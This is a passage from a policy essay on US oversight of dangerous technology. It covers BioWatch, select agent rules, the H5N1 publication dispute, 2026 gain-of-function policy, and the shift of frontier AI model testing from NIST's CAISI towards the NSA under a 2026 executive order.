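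GAO then recommended that the department stop planning upgrades until it knew what the existing system could do, and the department generally agreed. Its next replacement plan, Biological Detection for the 21st Century, relied on a network of sensors and software to detect anything unusual in the air, but GAO found limitations in the main technologies. The department later paused the programme while it reassessed what it needed, according to an official's Senate testimony reported in Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

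Workers still collect the filters by hand. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) describes a system that FEMA now runs in more than 30 metropolitan areas, covering about a third of the population. Its performance measures for local agencies are whether samplers are working, staff are trained and filters reach the laboratory on time. These measures are sensible for the people who collect filters, but they do not show whether the network would detect an attack.

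In September 2026, Department of Homeland Security officials said they had to rethink biological detection because of new technologies (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). Two months later, the department named eight finalists in a prize contest worth nearly $1 million. It wants software that can search all the genetic material in an air sample for unknown threats, including germs designed on a computer, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). Each finalist receives up to $10,000, so this is still early research. Such software could also make false alarms more common, because it would look for anything unfamiliar instead of checking against a fixed list of germs.

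BioWatch may have survived partly because, as Mauroni (2026) writes in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, nobody wanted to be blamed for shutting down a flawed system that might one day detect a real attack. Mauroni, who has followed these programmes for two decades, also faults Congress for not funding improvements and Homeland Security's early leaders for not using the Pentagon's detection technology. If these criticisms are right, a more experienced security agency might have done better.

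### Secrecy, haste and rare events

Secrecy explains only part of this record. Leaving the total out of the 2006 assessment protected no secret, because the results were classified anyway. The committee guessed that the analysts had wanted to soften some stark numbers. The successor committee in 2010 named security restrictions as one cause of poor transparency, but put more weight on complexity and bad documentation. Secrecy probably made mistakes last longer, because few outside statisticians had the chance to look for them. A statistician could have found the error about repeat attacks by setting *λ* to 1, which should give an infinite number of attacks but gives 1.25.

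Some secrecy was reasonable. Homeland Security reveals the locations of the BioWatch samplers to prospective local partners only if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Terrorists who do not know where the samplers are cannot easily avoid them, just as the terrorists in the example could not respond to a defence they had not seen.

BioWatch went into service before anyone had tested it properly, mainly because of haste. That was understandable in 2003, so soon after the anthrax letters, and a civilian agency might have done the same. The health department showed similar haste when it ordered VaxGen's anthrax vaccine. But haste cannot explain why Homeland Security still had no performance requirements for BioWatch in 2015, twelve years later.

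Other difficulties would have arisen at any agency. Nobody can release live anthrax in a city to see whether the samplers work, so the department had to use test chambers and harmless substitutes. Analysts also had hardly any biological attacks from which to estimate probabilities. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in 2009 that a model predicting rare events that have never happened cannot be validated. Analysts can still report uncertainty when they study rare events, and an honest assessment would have made it obvious. Yet Homeland Security's analysts rarely mentioned it to the 2010 committee, and the contractors for one model said they usually left it out of the results they gave to users.

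### How outsiders came to see the work

Homeland Security deserves credit for commissioning the first review itself, as its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* pointed out. Congress asked for the 2010 review, and members of Congress requested GAO's study of BioWatch. The reviewers had access to staff, contractors and test results that a critic working from public documents would not have had.

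The first committee and the department disagreed about access to the full 2006 report. In an interim report late that year, the committee was much less critical of the assessment than it later became, and the department subsequently quoted it as calling the assessment "adequate but incomplete". The committee explained that it had read the full report only after issuing the interim one. The department replied that, according to its security records, copies went to the committee's chair, one other member and the Academies' headquarters that October. Whichever account was right, distributing a few controlled copies was a poor way to inform the whole committee.

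The department received a draft of the final review in January 2008 to check for classified information, and its staff used that access to write their rebuttal. The Council published the review that September without changing its verdict.

The committee could publish so much because it separated the method from the results. It printed the formulas, the stages of the attack and the number of paths, but illustrated the ranking with invented data. Readers could judge the mathematics without learning which germs the government feared most. The same approach might suit classified AI benchmarks, except where the method itself is dangerous to reveal.

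## Controls on biologists and the dispute over publishing the H5N1 flu papers

While Homeland Security was ranking germs by the deaths they might cause, other parts of the government were controlling who could handle them and trying to limit what scientists published about them. Congress backed the handling rules with prison terms, but the government has mostly had to ask scientists to limit what they publish.

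### Who may handle a dangerous germ

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Staff became suspicious when he called to complain about slow delivery, and police later found the unopened vials in his car's glove compartment. No law stopped a private citizen from owning the bacteria, but Harris had used a false letterhead to pose as a laboratory, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) traces the American controls to this case. Morse, a CDC scientist, had co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules.

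Under a 1996 law, the CDC drew up a list of select agents, at first 42 germs and toxins, and registered laboratories that shipped or received them. Laboratories that only stored them did not have to register. When the FBI asked in 2001 which laboratories had the strain found in the anthrax letters, the CDC's list of laboratories was probably incomplete.

Two new laws closed this gap. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors do not have to show that the owner planned an attack. The act also barred certain "restricted persons" from possessing select agents:

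- fugitives, and people charged with or convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- people with a past commitment to a mental institution, or whom a court has found mentally "defective"
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- foreigners in the country illegally
- nationals of countries that the State Department considers repeated supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents

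The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 then required every laboratory with a select agent to register, even if it never shipped one. For human diseases, the system works like this:

1. The laboratory registers with the CDC, which can inspect it.
2. It decides which staff need access and sends their names and fingerprints to the government.
3. The FBI checks whether any of them is a restricted person. It also checks whether a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects them of a terrorist crime, of involvement with a violent organisation or of working for a foreign power.
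4. The CDC grants or refuses access.

The Department of Agriculture runs a parallel system for animal and plant diseases. Some safety experts had expected the rules to affect 200 to 250 laboratories, but officials counted 1,653 with listed agents, according to The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. By the end of 2012, more than 400 institutions had registered and 13,171 people were approved to work with the agents.

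A civilian agency makes the final decision in this system, but the law gives it no discretion over restricted persons. An Iranian doctoral student on a visa cannot work with anthrax, however good the student's record, while a Canadian in the same laboratory can. A person whom an intelligence agency suspects may also find it hard to rebut the suspicion if the evidence is secret.

Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new security law. It relied instead on public health rules dating back to 1900, which require scientists who want to work with dangerous germs to have suitable training and a state licence. These rules mainly test scientists' competence, rather than whether they might be a threat, as the American rules do.

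### What the checks achieved

Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories sent the government 727 reports of possible incidents with select agents. Of these, 639 concerned possible releases, 88 concerned losses, and none concerned theft. Officials confirmed only one loss, a shipment that the FBI concluded a commercial carrier had destroyed by mistake. Congress wrote the laws behind these reports to stop theft, but they mostly produced evidence about accidents, which is also useful.

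The absence of thefts is encouraging, but nobody kept comparable records before the laws, so it does not show that the checks prevented any. Many select agents also occur in nature, where someone with microbiology training could collect them. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax case was an Army scientist with authorised access. To reduce the risk from insiders, the government later set stricter rules for the 13 most dangerous agents, including ongoing staff assessments and yearly briefings on how to spot a colleague who may be a threat.

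In one survey Morse cites, 93.4 percent of the researchers who replied thought the government should regulate these agents. Many of them also worried that accidentally breaking the rules could damage their careers.

### The Butler and Kurtz prosecutions

The case of Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, gave them some reason to worry. In January 2003 Butler reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. FBI agents rushed to Lubbock, and Butler then said in a written statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials. Prosecutors charged him with 15 counts of smuggling and lying to federal officials. They also accused him of illegally moving samples out of Tanzania and on to Army laboratories in the United States. That September they added 54 more charges, Brickley reported in *Plague researcher charged with new crimes*.

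Many of the new charges against Butler, such as tax fraud and diverting clinical trial payments that belonged to his university, had little to do with plague. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of smuggling and of lying to the FBI, but convicted him on 47 of the 69 counts, for fraud and for shipping samples improperly (Miller, in *Thomas Butler convicted*). The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, seven fewer than he might have received, according to Malakoff's *Butler Gambles on Appeal* (2004). Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the conviction and sentence.

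Scientists disagreed about what the verdict meant. Miller's *Butler verdict perplexes* quotes prominent supporters who thought the acquittals vindicated Butler, and a few researchers who thought the convictions proved him partly guilty. The fraud counts make the case a poor example of a scientist punished only for sloppy paperwork. Still, the investigation began because Butler reported missing vials, and other researchers may have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet.

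The case of Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, involved even less danger. Kurtz used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. In May 2004 he called emergency services because his wife had died in her sleep. Police noticed his laboratory equipment and alerted the FBI, which searched the house and investigated him under the biological weapons law that the PATRIOT Act had widened.

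A grand jury instead charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud. Prosecutors alleged that Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, had ordered $256 worth of bacteria for Kurtz from the American Type Culture Collection, whose terms did not allow Ferrell to pass them on. Ferrell pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. In April 2008, almost four years after the search, a judge dismissed the case against Kurtz because the indictment did not describe a crime.

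In both cases investigators suspected bioterrorism, but prosecutors charged ordinary offences instead. They had done the same with Harris in 1995, when they had no better law to use. By 2004 they had one but did not charge Kurtz under it, which suggests that they could not apply it to his case. The FBI would probably have pursued both men whichever agency ran the select agent list. The security framing and the fear that followed the anthrax letters explain the prosecutions better than the choice of agency does.

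### Papers per research dollar

In 2010 a team at Carnegie Mellon University that included Beatrice Dias and Elizabeth Casman published the main attempt to measure how much the laws had hindered research. The team counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola, excluding reviews and other papers that the rules did not affect, and compared the totals with federal funding listed in two databases. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. Morse gives the average number of papers per million dollars.

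| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The researchers concluded that select agent work had become roughly two to five times as expensive, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*. But papers on *Klebsiella*, which the laws did not cover, also became more expensive. If the same trend affected all three organisms, dividing out the *Klebsiella* increase leaves the cost per paper about 3.7 times as high for anthrax and 1.5 times as high for Ebola.

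The laws may not explain all of that remainder either. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research being funded. Animal experiments in high-containment laboratories cost far more than test-tube work, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The surge in funding may also have contributed, because NIH's biodefense budget rose about thirtyfold between 2001 and 2003, and scientists could hardly increase their output of good papers that quickly. Some of the money also went towards developing drugs and vaccines, where the goal is a product rather than a paper.

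Surveys from 2004 and 2005 provide more direct evidence that the rules burdened researchers. About 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and more than 20 percent said the rules were affecting their collaborations.

The number of papers rose after 2002 and more institutions took part, despite fears that the laws would drive scientists out of the field. New researchers arrived, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research. Scientists told the Carnegie Mellon team that their partnerships had survived, but that sending samples, especially abroad, had become slow and tedious.

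### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

The select agent laws control germs and people, but not ideas. The main American policy on publishing research dates from September 1985. According to Physics Today, officials in the early 1980s had used export rules and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners were attending. Scientific societies protested. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a good deal of American technology, but little of it from open university research.

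President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. A funding agency may control such work or restrict its publication only by classifying it, and must consider whether to classify it before awarding the grant.

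A year earlier, Reagan had ordered agencies to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" information on their computers, but he rejected that middle category for university science. The directive on university science makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export control laws. Physics Today called its provision for continuing review a loophole. According to the First Amendment Coalition, the Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in 2008 and again in a later memorandum.

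The rule is clear, and it prevents officials from quietly discouraging publication of work they have not classified. But it offers no good way to handle a result that is too dangerous to publish and that foreign doctors also need to know about.

### The H5N1 papers

Two papers on bird flu created that problem in 2011. The H5N1 strain began infecting people in 1997, nearly always through close contact with poultry. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal. The virus did not pass easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could.

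NIH's infectious disease institute funded two teams, one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin and the other under Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Each team produced a form of H5N1 that could spread through the air between laboratory mammals. This was dual-use research of concern, meaning research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. NIH did not know how sensitive the results were until the teams had submitted papers to journals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

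The government turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts in biology, law, security and other fields, which had first met in 2005. The health secretary appoints its voting members and NIH runs its office. Defence, intelligence and other agencies send non-voting representatives.

The board reviewed the papers that autumn and concluded that publishing them in full would do more harm than good. It recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would receive the full version privately.

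The health department passed on this request but had no authority to enforce it. It had failed once before to persuade a journal not to publish a paper. Kawaoka had submitted his work to *Nature*, a British journal, and Fouchier had sent his to *Science*, an American one. Both journals voluntarily delayed publication.

In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including both teams, suspended this kind of experiment to allow time for debate. US agencies agreed to observe the moratorium in research they funded. A year later 40 researchers declared it over, CIDRAP reported in *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*. Critics could reasonably object that the scientists under scrutiny had decided when the pause should end.

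### Why limited sharing failed

The board's plan depended on sharing the missing details with only some people, and export law made this difficult. Fundamental research is exempt from export controls only if the government does not require a security review before publication. If a grant includes such a requirement, the researcher may need a licence to share results with a foreigner, even a colleague in the same laboratory, because sharing them with a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export". An attempt to control one dangerous paper could therefore have brought a laboratory's routine conversations under export law.

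Freedom of information law created another problem, because a federal agency needs a legal exemption to withhold unclassified documents. Classifying the details would have solved this but shut out most of the foreign health officials the board wanted to reach.

Those officials had a strong claim to the results. Under an international agreement, countries that provide flu samples share in the benefits of research on them. If the United States withheld the findings, some countries might stop sending samples, and the world could miss the start of a pandemic. A group of experts that the WHO convened in February 2012 recommended full publication.

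Limited sharing also raised practical questions about who would store the details, vet the applicants and punish leaks. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for people who needed the information, while *Nature*'s editors said they would not consider redacting papers in future. The Congressional Research Service thought the government might overcome these obstacles if it spent enough, since it was already vetting scientists for access to select agents. The health department decided limited sharing was not feasible for these two papers.

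### The board reverses itself

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It unanimously recommended that *Nature* publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone cause serious harm in the near future, and that the results might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus. It also worried about damaging international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would immediately help someone with bad intentions. It doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new pandemic strain before it spread. Both groups wanted the government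 to create a secure way to share sensitive results.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained to NIH in a letter that soon leaked. He wrote that officials had planned the meeting to "produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not suggest a sinister motive. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the decision would affect them. The board heard from nobody who tracked H5N1 in the field. Osterholm also called the board's classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by CIDRAP, the centre he directs.

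NIH replied that Osterholm had misunderstood some points, had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, and had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. That answers part of the complaint, but a dissenting member's remarks are a weak substitute for an independent expert's.

### Openness without much power

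The board's openness had advantages. It published its votes and the minority's arguments. The US agencies that decide whether to keep software flaws secret have never done this. The board's members heard from the authors, journal editors and foreign health specialists, and changed their advice. The public could follow most of the dispute, though not the classified briefing, and NIH had to answer its critic in detail.

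It is less clear that the board protected science. It first advised withholding the methods, and dropped this advice partly because nobody had found a workable way to share them selectively. The journals could also have ignored the board. *Nature* commissioned its own risk assessment, which favoured full publication.

The board's independence was also limited. NIH had paid for both studies, and its staff planned the meeting to judge them. As in the equities problem at the NSA, an agency that benefited from an activity was helping to decide whether it was too dangerous. Placing the board in a civilian agency had changed the direction of the likely bias but had not removed it. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes an independent regulator for all such research, whoever pays for it and whether or not it is classified.

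A security agency might have taken the risk of misuse more seriously, but would have had little more control over the outcome. Fouchier had done his work in the Netherlands, and the government had not classified either project before awarding the grants. By the time anyone in Washington noticed the danger, the results already existed. The board thought officials should have identified the problem much earlier.

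### Reviews before the research begins

The government released its first review policy in the same week as the board's second vote. The policy required agencies to check the research they funded on 15 germs and toxins for seven types of experiment. NIH examined 785 projects and found ten of concern, seven of them on influenza.

A fixed list of germs was easy to apply but left obvious gaps. In 2001, scientists working on pest control had unexpectedly made a mousepox virus that vaccination could not stop, which raised fears about smallpox, a related virus. A review based on the list might have missed the project, and no review could have relied on the scientists to predict the result. The policy also did not cover privately funded work.

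In 2014 the government told universities and other research institutions to set up their own reviews. That October, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives a germ a new or stronger property, such as the ability to spread more easily. NSABB advised on what should replace the pause. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance for reviewing work that might create a pandemic germ. The health department lifted the pause that December, after adopting its own review process.

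A 2024 policy combined the rules on dual-use research with those on potential pandemic pathogens. Institutions had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump issued an executive order to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials missed the deadline (Reason, 2025), and the replacement appeared on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

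### The 2026 ban

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the list of germs with a judgement about consequences. Research counts as dangerous if it could seriously harm society, for example by making a germ deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
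| Research that could potentially become dangerous | Allowed if a review finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research |
| Research in countries of concern, or abroad with institutions or people of concern | Banned |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of local oversight |

This approach could catch a project like the mousepox study, but scientists will find it harder to know in advance what it covers. A researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, so some may avoid whole subjects, including work that would help against a natural epidemic.

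A single new review body will advise the funding agencies. Its members must include specialists in law enforcement and national security, and intelligence and defence agencies can contribute information to its assessments. The Director of National Intelligence helps write the list of foreign institutions and people of concern. Projects critical to national security can be reviewed within 30 days, while others may take 90. Security agencies therefore have a larger formal role than on NSABB, though civilian agencies still award most of the grants.

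The new body could improve on the older system. It must report publicly every year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details, and it will see proposals before the work begins, which NSABB could not do with the H5N1 studies.

The policy is less clear about publication. It does not require journals to reject anything, but institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and researchers' safety plans can include limits on sharing their results. The 1985 directive allows such limits on unclassified work only where a statute provides for them. If agencies use the plans to require security reviews before publication, they could also revive the export problem NSABB encountered in 2012.

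Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to create the review body, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees. The 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous research remains in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. Laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. Officials acknowledge that a complete ban would need new legislation.

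The policy does not ban purely computational research, such as using AI to design a biological agent, unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern. The White House science office will instead gather officials from several agencies to monitor the subject. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had been studying the same risks under the 2024 policy. By September 2026, its official NIH web page listed only five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meeting since November 2024.

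## US frontier AI testing moves from a standards body towards the NSA

By 2026 some AI models could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and the US government had to decide who should test these models. NIST already had a small civilian unit for this work, but in June President Trump gave the main decision to the director of the NSA. Congress had settled a similar dispute in NIST's favour in 1987, but it did not vote on this one. Trump's order is public, but the tests and rules made under it are secret, so most of what the public knows about them comes from officials' remarks and reports that cite unnamed sources.

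### The civilian unit at NIST

President Biden created the US AI Safety Institute at NIST through an executive order in 2023. The institute had no power over AI companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it their major new models both before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for publishing the test results and did not cover every leading developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

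Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute, which his administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that year. CAISI kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported, although observers had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up the industry. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it reached new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

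CAISI had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led OpenAI's work on making language models behave as people intend. But no law required anyone in government or industry to listen to CAISI, and its leadership was unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months.

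### What section 3 of the order provides

In the same month, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Officials began drafting an order on testing such models, and the Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). An early draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

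Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a system with these parts:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials.
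3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power supplies and banks.

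The second part is loosely drafted. The order tells the three agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read literally, this means the director chooses the threshold. Most commentators, including Defense One in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, think the director also decides which models cross it.

The order's 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with other partners. News reports often describe it as a review before public release, but the order does not set the time between that sharing and a public launch. The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST's director. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing budgets and did not define a covered frontier model.

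The final clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to section 3, so officials can still use other laws to stop a release. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a company that disagrees with the NSA about its model cannot use the order to sue.

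### How voluntary the system is

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department's export control bureau used another law to tell Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau had apparently heard from another company that adversaries could get round the models' limits on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The resulting shutdown lasted nineteen days. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) pointed out that universities, banks and other customers had discovered that the government could suddenly switch off a product they depended on. OpenAI then limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to selected users for the first two weeks.

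The NSA's classified tests could not have been ready by 12 June. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days before the shutdown, but Transformer found that CAISI's results had little influence. The decision to shut down came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Commerce Department is civilian, yet the shutdown was as abrupt and poorly explained as critics feared NSA decisions would be, so moving model testing to Commerce would not be enough to make decisions predictable.

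The episode also put pressure on companies to join the voluntary programme, since a developer that refused would know what the government could do under export law. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, raised a further objection in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He argued that even a company that declines to hand over its model can be labelled "covered", based on a test it can neither see nor contest. The label carries no legal penalty, but customers and investors might still react to it.

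### CAISI stops publishing its evaluations

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models for the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's reasons for the change, which included a growing fear that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some officials thought the order had given CAISI's work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's plans.

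Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He called the NSA's expertise critical and did not ask for the agency to give up its new role, but he wanted CAISI to work alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's findings helped outside researchers and that its reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

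CAISI did publish at least one more evaluation. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report dated 8 July, covered a Chinese model that anyone could download. CAISI judged it probably the most capable model of its kind at release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from the previous December. Its hacking abilities matched those of an Anthropic model from February. The publication suggests that the government was mainly worried about reports on American models, though it has not explained the exception. The government also has little to lose by publishing a Chinese product's weaknesses, as GCHQ did when it criticised Huawei.

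Congress began asking about the unit's missing reports in August. In November, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the unit as having stopped publishing its research. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and NIST's head was running it temporarily.

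According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the unit's mandate is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This leaves classified evaluations to the security agencies. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made a similar split between unclassified and classified work, but NIST and the NSA were then protecting different computers. Now they may both test the same model, and the public could see a mild unclassified assessment without knowing that the NSA had reached a harsher one.

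Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had informally asked CAISI's staff to report to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring the unit more money and attention. A civilian testing unit can lose its independence this way without a security agency taking it over.

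### The NSA's wish for access and the intelligence-led task force

In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He said the agency was talking to leading developers, but did not name them or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or using a model to test the security of classified networks.

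The NSA also wants to use these models in its own work. In a separate memorandum on 5 June, Trump ordered the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was trying out Mythos on the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

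This gives the NSA an interest in the outcome of its own tests. A low threshold would cover more models, and the agency might see more of them before anyone else. A month of exclusive access to a model that finds software flaws would help spies as well as defenders. The order lets the parties agree on confidentiality and limits on use, but does not itself forbid the NSA from using the model for spying during the 30 days. No public evidence shows that the agency has done so.

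On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as well as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the group has concentrated on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton has had mostly good reviews in Washington.

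VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, but Trump has not given this as a reason. Trump's personal trust in Clayton may explain the choice just as well. If so, a future president could give the job to a civilian department.

### The unpublished framework and the rejected models

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete, but the White House would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, three unnamed sources said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the administration would show the framework only to participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The participants included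 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to an article reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

The White House also told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. That same day Cairncross said the government wanted American open models to become the world's first choice (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas officials can ask a company to switch off a model that runs on its own computers. The exclusion may do little harm while the best American models are closed, but it would become a serious gap if an open model crossed the NSA's threshold.

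VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release. He wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but gave no source and did not name the models or say what legal power the government had used. Some of them could be models already known from the summer, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Since section 3 gives officials no authority to reject a model, either the companies agreed to hold their models back or the government relied on another law. The difference matters because a court could review a formal order more easily than a private request.

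### The case for giving the work to the NSA

VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests and to handle a sudden encryption crisis, which AI companies' recent findings had made more plausible. CAISI's reputation shows that the government has other capable AI specialists, but a unit that receives $10 million a year cannot match an agency with tens of thousands of workers. The NSA also routinely breaks into well-defended networks, so its staff should be better at telling a real attack from one that works only in a laboratory.

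*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) opposes the new system but accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Published test questions would also lose their value quickly, because companies could train their models on them.

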